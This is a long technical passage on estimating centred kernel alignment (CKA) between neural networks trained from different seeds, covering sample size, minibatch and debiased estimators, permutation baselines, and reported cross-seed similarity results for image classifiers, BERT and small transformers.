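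Another way to handle an unpooled layer is to give every position its own row. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of how language models learn grammars, does this with every token position in its evaluation corpus. This adds rows but keeps the number of features at the width of the layer, so the feature form handles it easily. But the score now describes how the networks arrange tokens, not whole passages. Tokens from the same passage also resemble one another, so a million rows from a thousand passages give a less precise score than a million unrelated tokens would.

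For pooled features, a smaller sample saves compute mainly by reducing the number of forward passes, and that compute falls only in proportion to the sample size. A base-size vision transformer has about 86 million parameters and applies most of them at each of 197 positions, so it performs roughly 17 billion multiplications per image. Adding that image to a 768 × 768 feature matrix for CKA takes about 590,000.

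The amount of computation also grows with the number of pairs. *Unraveling Syntax* compares 30 seeds, which gives 435 pairs for every layer examined. Running each copy once and saving its features avoids rerunning it for every pair. Having many copies also makes the Gram form more efficient relative to the feature form, because the largest matrix product is computed once per copy and each pair then takes only *n*² multiplications. For 30 copies, 10,000 inputs and 768 features, the Gram form takes about 2.4 trillion multiplications in total and the feature form about 2.7 trillion.

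### Choosing a subset

The simplest remedy is to draw one random subset of inputs, save the list, and run every copy on it. This suits a large dataset with no rare groups that matter. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that scores from independent samples of one distribution converge to the score for the whole distribution, so a random subset estimates the right quantity. It also notes that the Gram matrix must be centred again on the subset, because rows and columns taken from a matrix centred on the full dataset are slightly off-centre.

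Sometimes researchers use a subset so that they can compute CKA on the same images as another measure. Li and Ni computed CKA only on the half of their test images that they had kept out of the Procrustes fit, even though CKA needs no alignment.

A class-stratified subset takes a set number of inputs from each class. Stratification matters most when the sample is small compared with the number of classes. If we draw 1,000 images at random from 1,000 equally common classes, about 37% of the classes will be missing. At 10,000 images, we'd expect to miss fewer than one. Stratification stops class counts from varying between subsets, but it needs labels and can change what the score measures. If 95% of a hospital's scans are normal, a subset with equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans estimates similarity on a different mix of scans from the hospital's. Sampling each class in proportion to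 its frequency avoids this.

To see how much a score depends on which inputs were drawn, the tester computes CKA on, say, 100 random subsets of the same size and looks at the spread. This spread comes from sampling inputs for a fixed pair of networks and does not measure variation between seeds.

For this check, the subsets should be drawn without replacement from a much larger pool. Drawing with replacement, as in the standard bootstrap, puts some inputs into a subset more than once. Each network gives both copies of a repeated photograph the same representation, which raises the score. If the pool is too small, the subsets overlap heavily. Two subsets of 10,000 images from a pool of 12,000 share most of their images, so their scores will be close even if the pool is a poor sample of the images that matter.

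### Minibatch CKA

A subset reduces memory by ignoring most of the data. Minibatch CKA instead goes through all of it in small pieces. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, introduced it to compare the hidden layers of wide and deep image classifiers, whose activations were too large to hold in memory for a whole dataset. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle the inputs and divide them into *k* batches of equal size.
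2. Run both networks on the first batch and form the two small Gram matrices, *K* and *L*.
3. Compute three HSIC values, $h_{KL}$, $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$, with an estimator that has no small-sample bias.
4. Add them to three running totals, discard the activations and move on to the next batch.
5. After the last batch, take the ratio once:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k h_{KL}^{(i)}}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k h_{KK}^{(i)}}\;\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k h_{LL}^{(i)}}}.$$

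Computing CKA for each batch and averaging the scores gives a different answer from summing the HSIC values over batches and then taking the ratio. Suppose the three HSIC values are 8, 10 and 10 in one batch and 1, 2 and 2 in another. The batch scores are 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65, while the ratio of the totals is 9/12, or 0.75.

The ratio of the totals is the better estimate. Each batch's HSIC is an unbiased estimate of the HSIC for the whole dataset, so the errors average out over many batches and the final division uses three accurate numbers. Dividing within each batch instead gives ratios whose errors don't average to zero, however many batches of the same size are used. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their version converges to the value the same estimator would give with the entire dataset as one batch. Because the estimator is unbiased, the expected HSIC is also the same for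 any batch size, so a tester can choose a size that fits in the available memory.

They used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times, reshuffling each time. The extra passes help because HSIC compares pairs of inputs, and a single pass covers only the pairs that share a batch. With 10,000 images, each image is compared with 255 others in one pass, or about 2.6% of the dataset, and with about 23% after ten passes. A Gram matrix for 256 inputs takes half a megabyte of memory, compared with 0.8 GB for all 10,000.

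Other researchers working with large activations also adopted the method. *On Efficient Transformer-Based Image Pre-training for Low-Level Vision* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used batches of 300 and ten passes to compare layers of networks that sharpen images or remove noise and rain from them.

To compare several seeds, a program can run every copy on the same batch and update all the totals together. Ten copies need 55 totals, one for each of the 45 pairs and one for each copy with itself. With a Gaussian kernel, the tester should set the bandwidth once, from a pilot sample. Resetting it to the median distance in each batch would change the kernel slightly each time, so the totals would combine values from different kernels.

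Minibatches are most useful for unpooled layers and Gaussian kernels. For pooled features with a linear kernel, the running sums described earlier also process the data in batches, and they include every pair of inputs in a single pass.

### How many inputs are enough?

The most detailed test of sample size comes from Ciernik and colleagues, who compared 64 pre-trained image models. They took 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, computed CKA between the models at each size, and measured how much the scores changed from one size to the next. Linear CKA had settled by 10,000 images, as had every Gaussian version except the narrowest, which had a bandwidth of 0.2 and needed 30,000.

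They then checked those sizes on six of the models. For each pair, they computed linear CKA on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images and narrow-kernel CKA on 500 subsets of 30,000. The linear scores were stable for every pair. The narrow-kernel scores varied slightly more, even with three times as many images. This makes sense because a narrow kernel gives weight only to close neighbours, and whether an image has close neighbours in the subset depends heavily on which images are drawn.

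Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) used a much smaller sample in *Objectives Matter*, which compares vision transformers trained with different self-supervised methods. They computed minibatch CKA on 1,024 images in batches of 32. To check this choice, they took ten random layers of a base-size vision transformer and varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024 and the number of images from a thousand to a million. They found no noticeable differences.

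These results are compatible. Shekhar and colleagues used the unbiased estimator, which removes most of the drift in plain CKA scores as the sample grows. They were also looking for large contrasts, such as attention layers that were highly similar under one pair of training methods and entirely dissimilar under another. An error of 0.02 would not affect that conclusion, but it could easily affect a cross-seed comparison in which one training recipe scores 0.92 and another 0.93.

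Neither study tested copies of a model that differ only in seed. Ciernik and colleagues' six models differed in architecture, training method or both, so their figure of 10,000 examples is a sensible starting point for a cross-seed test, but they did not measure how many examples such a test needs.

Theory gives some idea of how quickly the error falls. Xiong and colleagues derived a bound for the centred kernel distance (CKD), CKA's unnormalised relative. For *M* inputs and layers from which $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons have been sampled, let $\varepsilon = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$. The variance of their estimate of CKD² is then at most a constant times

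$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2 .$$

The typical error shrinks with the square root of ε when the two networks are far apart, because the first term dominates. When they are nearly identical, the first term almost vanishes and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to ε. The faster rate should help cross-seed comparisons, where the networks are often close. The rate also doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space, so inputs such as photographs don't require exponentially larger samples.

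Xiong and colleagues recommend sampling about as many inputs as neurons, because beyond that point, adding inputs without adding neurons stops helping. That advice is mainly for neuroscientists, who can record only a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. A tester who has the whole final layer of both networks is sampling only the inputs. Xiong and colleagues have no equally complete theory for CKA, because the division in its formula complicates the analysis. As a rough guide, if the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, going from 1,000 inputs to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about three, and going from 10,000 to 50,000 cuts it by a factor of a little more than two.

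In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a network on microscope images of neurons from healthy people and from patients with one of three Parkinson's disease mutations. They computed cross-seed CKA on 10,000 images, 2,500 from each of the four classes, with 512 features per image. Each image was a small patch, and one microscope picture yielded up to 64 patches. Patches from the same picture share lighting, focus and often a culture of cells, so 10,000 patches may carry less information than 10,000 separate pictures.

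*Geometric Stability* (2026) caps its samples at 1,600 inputs, stratified by class where labels exist. The cap applies to the paper's own measure, which splits one network's features into random halves and checks whether both halves give similar distances between inputs. Across 15 models and two datasets, the measure changed by 0.0115 on average between 400 and 1,600 inputs. That change is small enough for the paper's purpose, but it is little evidence of how many inputs CKA needs, which weights directions by the square of their variance.

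The number of inputs needed depends so much on the purpose that it is safest to measure it. A tester can compute the score for a few pairs of copies at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs, and keep doubling until the change in score is well below the smallest difference that matters. With pooled features and linear CKA, computing the score takes so little compute that it is often simpler to use as many inputs as the compute budget for forward passes allows.

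### Every copy must see the same inputs

Even a small mismatch between the rows of two tables can lower the score a lot. In the four-input example from the previous section, network A compared with itself scores 1. If we swap rows 2 and 3 in one of the two tables, the score falls to 8/17, or about 0.47, although the network hasn't changed.

Such mistakes are easy to make because training software often shuffles the data and applies random crops by default. Two copies may then receive the same files in a different order, or different parts of the same photograph. The tester should turn off shuffling and random cropping, and save an identifier with every row.

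A less obvious mistake is to draw a new subset for each pair of copies. Each score is valid, because both copies processed the same images. But if pair 1–2 scores 0.90 and pair 1–3 scores 0.88, the gap could come from the copies or from the images. With one common subset, an unusual draw tends to move all the scores in the same direction, so much of its effect cancels when we compare them. To measure the effect of the draw, the tester can recompute all the scores on several common subsets.

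### The choice of dataset

A larger sample gives a more precise CKA score, but only for the kind of inputs it contains, because the variances that CKA uses as weights depend on the data. Suppose that the large feature shared by the two networks in the previous section separates animals from vehicles, while their small, unrelated features describe details within each group. On a mixed dataset, the networks score 0.94. On a dataset of animals alone, the shared feature hardly varies, so the unrelated features account for most of the remaining variance and the score falls towards zero. Adding more animal photographs would only make the estimate of that low score more precise.

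For the same reason, a score over all classes can hide disagreement within them. Park and colleagues computed CKA both within each class and over all four classes together, which is a simple way to check for this.

To measure the effect of the dataset, Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA between their 64 models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans. The scores differed between datasets. Some supervised models, for example, were very similar on photographs of pets but much less so on ImageNet. The ranking of model pairs was more consistent. The correlation between the pairwise scores on two datasets averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12, but it was weaker for datasets with an unusual visual structure, such as medical scans and photographs of aircraft.

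Pairs with a very high or very low average score varied least across datasets, while those in the middle varied most. Scores cannot exceed 1, which could produce part of this pattern by limiting how much scores near 1 can vary. Ciernik and colleagues therefore stretched the top of the scale with two transformations, and the pattern became more pronounced. If it also holds for copies that differ only in seed, a cross-seed CKA near 1 should depend less on the dataset than one near 0.6. But their pairs differed in much more than the seed, so this remains to be tested.

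The dataset seems to have less effect on how many inputs a tester needs. When Xiong and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet, the error in CKD fell at a similar rate on ImageNet test images and on images from a dataset built for macaque experiments.

Someone who plans to use a feature extractor on hospital scans should therefore run the cross-seed test on hospital scans, even if only a few thousand are available. Ten thousand ImageNet photographs would give a more precise score, but it would measure stability on those photographs rather than on scans.

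## How does a small sample distort the score, and can the distortion be removed?

Plug-in CKA, the score we get by putting the sampled features straight into the formula, is too high when there are few inputs. Two networks that have nothing in common should score about 0, but with 768 independent features each and only 256 inputs, they score about 0.75. A correction available since 2007 removes most of this error and needs little extra computation.

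### The score of two unrelated networks

Suppose two networks each have *d* independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the two networks' features are unrelated. Their true CKA, the value with unlimited inputs, is 0. In its feature form, plug-in CKA divides $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ by $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F$. We can find what it gives on *n* inputs by working out the average size of each part.

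The matrix $Y^\top X$ has *d*² entries. Each is a sum of products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages *n* − 1 after centring. The numerator is the sum of these squares, so it averages *d*²(*n* − 1). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this result in a slightly different form.

In $X^\top X$, the *d*(*d* − 1) off-diagonal entries also have squares that average *n* − 1. The *d* diagonal entries are sums of squares, so they are much larger, and their squares average (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1). Together these come to *d*(*n* − 1)(*n* + *d*). The same holds for $Y^\top Y$, so the ratio of the expected values is

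$$\frac{d^2(n-1)}{d(n-1)(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

The average of a ratio is close to the ratio of the averages when *n* and *d* are large, but not exactly equal to it. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding large-sample formula for networks of different widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, which is $1/\sqrt{(1+n/d_1)(1+n/d_2)}$.

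Real features are correlated and differ in variance. If we rotate them onto their principal components, with variances $\lambda_i$, the same calculation gives the same formula, but *d* is now the participation ratio

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio counts the directions that carry most of the variance. It equals 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A layer with 768 features may therefore behave like a much narrower one. The table shows the plug-in score of two unrelated networks with the same participation ratio.

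| Participation ratio | 256 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 768 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Copies of a network that differ only in seed are rarely unrelated, so we also need the error for networks with a true CKA of *c*. For Gaussian features with equal participation ratios, the ratio of expected values becomes

$$c+(1-c)\,\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

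A small sample therefore raises the score part of the way from its true value to 1. High scores rise less, but the differences between them shrink. With a participation ratio of 768 and 1,000 inputs, true scores of 0.90 and 0.95 become about 0.94 and 0.97, so the difference between them shrinks by almost half.

The error can also make two equally stable training recipes appear to differ. Suppose both have a true cross-seed CKA of 0.80, but one produces features with a participation ratio of 20 and the other 200. On 1,000 inputs, the plug-in scores are about 0.80 and 0.83. The second recipe looks more stable only because its features spread over more directions.

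### Each input compared with itself

The error comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. CKA's numerator adds up the products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. $K_{ii}$ is the squared length of input *i*'s feature vector, which is never negative, so the product $K_{ii}L_{ii}$ adds to the score even if the networks are unrelated. The products for different inputs can have either sign, and in unrelated networks they tend to cancel.

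In the Gaussian example, if we leave out centring for simplicity, the diagonals of the Gram matrices supply the whole expected numerator and, with 768 features and 256 inputs, about 75% of each network's comparison with itself. Each vector is far more similar to itself than to any other, so with this few inputs both Gram matrices resemble multiples of the identity matrix. Any two multiples of the identity have a CKA of 1, whatever the networks have learned.

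The population version of HSIC compares inputs drawn independently of each other, so it has no term for an input paired with itself. The sample estimate includes these terms, and Chun and colleagues show that they create an error proportional to 1/*n*. The terms lie on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which holds only *n* of the *n*² entries, so their influence shrinks as the sample grows.

### The unbiased HSIC estimator

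In *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) derived an estimator of HSIC that is correct on average for any sample of at least four inputs. They used it to choose the columns of a dataset most closely related to its labels.

Let $k_{12}$ be the similarity of inputs 1 and 2 in network A, and $l_{12}$ their similarity in network B. If inputs 1 to 4 are independent draws, then

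$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\mathbb E[k_{12}l_{12}]-2\,\mathbb E[k_{12}l_{13}]+\mathbb E[k_{12}l_{34}].$$

The last two terms do the centring. To estimate each term without bias, Song and colleagues average over sets of inputs in which none appears twice. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals, and define

$$t_2=\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L),\qquad t_3=\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1,\qquad t_4=(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1).$$

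| Expected value | Sum over distinct inputs | Number of ordered choices |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb E[k_{12}l_{12}]$ | $t_2$ | *n*(*n* − 1) |
| $\mathbb E[k_{12}l_{13}]$ | $t_3-t_2$ | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) |
| $\mathbb E[k_{12}l_{34}]$ | $t_4-4t_3+2t_2$ | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) |

The subtractions take out the cases in which inputs meant to be different coincide. For example, $t_3$ includes cases in which inputs 2 and 3 are the same, and these add up to $t_2$. Dividing each sum by its number of choices and collecting terms gives

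$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[t_2+\frac{t_4}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,t_3}{n-2}\right].$$

For linear CKA, we can get the same number without building a Gram matrix. If *X* and *Y* are centred and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the squared lengths of input *i*'s feature vectors in the two networks, the bracket equals

$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2-\frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i a_ib_i+\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_i b_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

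A program that already computes linear CKA from the features needs only the squared lengths in addition.

### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC values in the ratio. In the earlier four-input example, networks A and B share their larger feature and have a plug-in score of 16/17, or 0.94. Every feature vector has a squared length of 5/4. The bracketed term in the estimator is 16 − 12.5 + 4.17 = 7.67 when A is compared with B, and 17 − 12.5 + 4.17 = 8.67 when either network is compared with itself, so debiased CKA is 7.67/8.67, or 0.88.

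Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and negative values are valid. If network A had only the feature $u_2$ and network B only $u_3$, plug-in CKA would be 0 and debiased CKA −0.5. The debiased score would be negative because two unrelated features measured on four inputs usually show some correlation by chance, whereas $u_2$ and $u_3$ show none. A tester who averages over many pairs of copies should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would push the average up again.

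The correction does not remove random error. A debiased score from 256 inputs is about right on average, but any single score may be far off. Song and colleagues prove that the error in HSIC shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ when the kernel values lie between 0 and 1.

Some bias remains because a ratio of three unbiased estimates is not unbiased. Chun and colleagues calculate that this bias also shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and in their experiments it was much smaller than the biases in HSIC. Minibatch CKA reduces it further by averaging the HSIC values over several samples before dividing.

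### The shuffled-pair control

Kornblith and colleagues added the debiased version to an updated edition of their paper, but Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that plug-in scores continued to appear in publications. They compared a 1,024-by-1,024 table of random numbers with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plug-in CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The formula for unequal widths predicts that plug-in CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

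Their second test used real data, comparing the layers of two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 photographs. They then shuffled the rows of the brain data, so that each photograph's features were paired with the response to a different photograph. This destroys any real correspondence between the two datasets but preserves the structure within each.

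Shuffling the pairing barely lowered plug-in CKA but reduced debiased CKA to zero. On the correctly paired data, only debiased CKA showed a pattern known from earlier research, in which early layers resemble early visual areas of the brain and late layers resemble later ones. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, plug-in CKA was the same before and after shuffling, and debiased CKA showed no correspondence in either case.

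Murphy and colleagues suggest that plug-in CKA responds partly to a general pattern shared by all brain responses to images. The diagonal offers a simpler explanation. The average plug-in score over all possible shuffles is exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)}{(n-1)\,\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\sqrt{\hat d_A\,\hat d_B}}{n-1},$$

where *K* and *L* are centred and $\hat d_A$ and $\hat d_B$ are the participation ratios measured on the sample. This depends only on how many directions each table varies along, so two tables with no pattern in common can still score well above zero. It also fits the observation by Murphy and colleagues that plug-in scores rise as the data come to resemble unstructured noise, which has a high participation ratio.

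The same control also helps check that software computes debiased CKA correctly. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied it to the final-layer features of three image classifiers. The paper compared each classifier with a copy whose neurons had been rescaled by random factors, with compensating changes elsewhere that kept the network's outputs the same. Debiased CKA was between 0.90 and 0.94 for matched images, but at most 0.0005 after shuffling. The shuffled scores have no confidence intervals and came from 2,048 images, compared with 25,000 for the matched scores, but the difference in CKA is too large for that to matter.

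In the same experiment, another measure, Bures similarity, still gave 0.26 to 0.29 on shuffled pairs, so a Bures score of 0.3 is not comparable to a debiased CKA score of 0.3.

### When the features are also a sample

Neuroscientists record only some of the neurons in a brain region, and this distorts CKA in the opposite direction. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low, by a factor of about

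$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{d_A-1}{q_A}\right)\left(1+\frac{d_B-1}{q_B}\right)}},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the numbers of features sampled, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the participation ratios of the full representations. The formula assumes that every feature has the same variance. In one of their simulations, two systems with a participation ratio of 300 were perfectly aligned. With 200 sampled neurons from each, the formula gives a debiased score of 0.40 instead of 1.

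The cause is again self-comparison, this time of features. To compute the denominator, we compare each network with itself by pairing all of its features with one another. This includes pairing each feature with itself, which makes the denominator too large. The numerator pairs features from different networks, so it doesn't have this problem. Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by leaving out the self-pairings.

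The random-table test cannot reveal this error because the true score there is 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. Chun and colleagues therefore dispute Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of features.

We can usually observe every feature in the final layer of an artificial network, so debiased CKA needs no further correction for feature sampling if we want to compare these particular layers. Adding that correction would estimate the similarity of hypothetical, much wider layers from which the real features were drawn.

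The correction does matter if a tester keeps a random subset of features to save memory. Suppose an unpooled layer has 150,528 features and a participation ratio of 50, and the tester keeps 1,000 features from each copy. Even two perfectly aligned copies would then score about 0.95, and the tester could mistake the shortfall from 1 for an effect of the seed.

### Why some bias always remains

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be free of bias in every case. Their proof uses a network A whose features are all the same function of the input, and a network B in which each feature is that same function with probability *p* and an unrelated one otherwise. The true CKA is

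$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}.$$

An estimator uses only a finite number of B's features. The number that match A follows a binomial distribution, so the estimator's average value must be a polynomial in *p*. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so the two cannot be equal across any range of *p*.

This example samples features, but the argument also works when all features are known and only the inputs are sampled. If a share *p* of all inputs is of one kind, the average of any estimator is again a polynomial in *p*, while CKA is generally a ratio.

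### The centred kernel distance

The square of the centred kernel distance (CKD), $h_{KK}+h_{LL}-2h_{KL}$, avoids the problem because it has no division, and a sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased. Xiong and colleagues divide each Gram matrix by the number of features before computing the three HSIC values. If the tester has every feature, the estimator of Song and colleagues works for all three terms. If the features are a sample, $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ also need the correction for features paired with themselves.

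The bound on CKD's error, given earlier, falls as the number of inputs and features grows, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. By contrast, the number of images needed to learn how a single neuron responds to every possible image grows exponentially with the images' dimension. The constant in the bound depends on the fourth powers of the activations, so rare, very large activations could still make the estimate less precise.

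Because CKD involves no division, it depends on the scale of the features. If one copy's features are exactly those of another multiplied by 1.1, CKA is 1, but CKD² is 0.044 times the first copy's $h_{KK}$. Two copies of equal scale would have the same CKD² if their CKA were 0.978. CKD therefore mixes differences in arrangement with differences in size, although a linear probe could cancel a difference in size by shrinking its weights. CKD also has no fixed maximum, so its values are hard to compare across layers. Dividing by an estimate of the scale would solve both problems but bring the bias back.

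Normalisation adds its own error when data are scarce, because CKA needs accurate estimates of three quantities to produce one score. Xiong and colleagues ranked pairs of systems by similarity, using four artificial networks and recordings from three brain regions in each of two monkeys. Rankings from small samples were closer to the full-data rankings with CKD than with CKA. Those systems may differ in scale far more than copies of one network do, so CKD's advantage may not carry over to cross-seed tests.

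CKD is also convenient for comparing many copies. Sampling error can make some estimated squared distances negative, but Xiong and colleagues correct the whole table of distances by setting the negative eigenvalues of the matrix of HSIC values to zero. A tester can then place each copy at a point in Euclidean space, with distances between points that exactly match the corrected table, and look for clusters or outliers among the seeds.

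### Permutation baselines

A permutation baseline turns the shuffled-pair control into a zero point for any similarity score. Gröger and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute the score *s* for the correctly paired tables.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ, which leaves about 5% of the scores above it.
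4. Report

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

The rescaling keeps a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. It also nearly reverses the small-sample error. If a true score *c* appears as *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*, where *b* is the score of unrelated networks, then subtracting *b* and dividing by 1 − *b* recovers *c*. Because the threshold is slightly above the average shuffled score, the calibrated value is slightly low. This near-reversal explains why Gröger and colleagues found that their method closely matched the existing debiasing formulas for CKA. The method also works for measures that have no such formula.

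The correction can change a study's conclusion. Earlier research had reported that image and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 captioned images, with up to eight times as many features as inputs. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours.

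That study took the best match over all pairs of layers, which also raises the score because comparing more layers makes a high match by chance more likely. The shuffled runs must then include the same search. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this by applying each shuffle to every layer and then taking the maximum. A cross-seed test that compares only the final layers doesn't need this step.

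Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If some come in groups, such as patches cut from the same microscope image, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling within groups or moving whole groups together. Two trained copies almost always have something in common, so a score above the shuffled scores is little evidence of stability. The shuffled scores are more useful as a baseline for rescaling the original score.

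Xiong and colleagues accept that empirical zero points have curbed overconfident claims of similarity, but object that these baselines do not correct for biased sampling of inputs or neurons. A shuffled baseline shows what unrelated networks would score. It cannot show that two identical representations would score 0.40 because too few features were sampled, and it cannot correct for a set of photographs that does not represent the images that matter.

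They also recommend the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate a score's uncertainty, for CKD in general, but warn that it becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero. Copies that differ only in seed may be that close, and testing whether their distance is zero requires another method, such as a permutation test designed for that question.

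## How similar are networks trained from different seeds?

Cross-seed CKA can range from near 0 to near 1, depending on the networks' width, their training task and the layer compared. The first measurements came from small image classifiers trained with labels, and may not hold for pre-trained feature extractors. All copies of a ten-category classifier must separate the same ten groups of images by the final layer, which pushes them towards similar representations. Pre-training without labels may allow copies to differ more.

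### Width in small image classifiers

Kornblith and colleagues varied the width (channels per layer) of a small convolutional network. At each width, they compared ten copies trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights, using plug-in linear CKA on the test images. The score between copies approached 1 as the networks became wider, and it did so at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones.

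Copies were generally more similar to other networks of their own width than to the widest network. Narrow copies must therefore share some features of their arrangement that wide networks lack. If a narrow network were a wide one plus random errors, it would resemble the wide network more than another narrow copy, which would have random errors of its own.

Wider layers can also raise a plug-in score artificially, since their features may spread over more directions. This is unlikely to explain the result, because with the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, even unrelated networks with a participation ratio of 500 would score only about 0.05. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio had also found in an earlier study that wider networks learn more similar representations, so the effect is well supported for small classifiers. It is an open question how far it extends to pre-trained extractors, which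 are usually much wider.

The labels seem to account for part of the agreement. In a version of the network with 64 features after pooling, Kornblith and colleagues found that two copies shared about ten directions, the same as the number of categories. The copies also agreed on more than the categories. In a larger network, CKA computed within each category and then averaged was similar to CKA computed on all images together. However, each within-category score used only a tenth of the images, which makes plug-in CKA somewhat too high and weakens this evidence.

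### Copies of BERT compared layer by layer

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) made a similar comparison for a pre-trained text encoder. They used five pairs of BERT-Base models that another group had pre-trained from different seeds, without fine-tuning. Each model has 12 layers of 768 features. The inputs were sentences from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres.

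They computed the distance from each layer of one copy to every layer of both copies, then averaged the results over the five pairs. One distance was one minus linear CKA, and the others were based on projection-weighted CCA and Procrustes alignment. They could then express the effect of changing the seed as an equivalent change in depth, measured in layers.

According to CKA, layer 7 of one network was closer to layer 7 of a copy trained from a different seed than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own network. With the Procrustes distance, changing the seed had about the same effect as moving four or five layers within one network. With projection-weighted CCA, changing the seed had a larger effect than moving from layer 7 to any other layer in the same network.

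Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialisation adds noise mainly to the small principal components. Layers of the same network can share this noise because each BERT layer adds its result to its input, so much of the input carries through to the next layer. CCA gives the small components more weight than CKA does, so it makes layers of one network look similar and networks trained from different seeds look different.

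Ding and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear probes changed a lot with layer depth but only slightly with the seed. This favours CKA over CCA for someone who wants to train a probe. However, CKA gives little weight to small components, so it can miss the loss of most of them.

The comparison is good evidence that CKA can match corresponding layers in separately pre-trained copies of BERT. It doesn't show that the copies are nearly identical, because a layer can be more similar to its counterpart than to a distant layer and still differ from both.

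### The number of training tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) reports more precise values for small transformers trained on the geometry of 5,075 real cities. The training data contains only random identification numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, not the cities' coordinates. There are seven types of question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three.

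Park trained three copies of a six-layer transformer for each set of tasks and computed plug-in linear CKA at layer 5. The inputs were about 4,500 cities, with 256 features each.

| What differs between the two models | Tasks per model | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 2 | 0.89 or higher for every pair of tasks compared |
| The tasks, and in most cases the seed | 2 | Above 0.84 |
| The tasks, and in most cases the seed | 1 | As low as 0.48 |
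| As above, but one model failed to learn its task | 1 | Near 0 |

For some tasks, networks trained on that task alone varied considerably even when they differed only in seed. They became more similar as the number of training tasks increased. The study also reports an average similarity of about 0.85 between models trained on two or three tasks each, with no tasks in common. That average reflects differences in training tasks as well as seeds, so it does not measure the effect of seed alone.

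One proposed explanation is the multitask scaling hypothesis. Many ways of representing the cities internally may be good enough for one task, but fewer will work for several tasks at once, so networks trained from different seeds have fewer ways to differ. The single-task models generally performed their own tasks well, which fits this explanation.

Park's experiment does not fully separate the number of tasks from the variety of the data. Every model processed 42 million training examples, but each task had only one million distinct ones. A two-task model was therefore trained on twice as many distinct examples as a single-task model, each half as often. The arrangements were largely fixed after the first 15% of training, so longer training would probably not have made the single-task copies more similar. A single-task model with two million distinct examples would be a more direct control.

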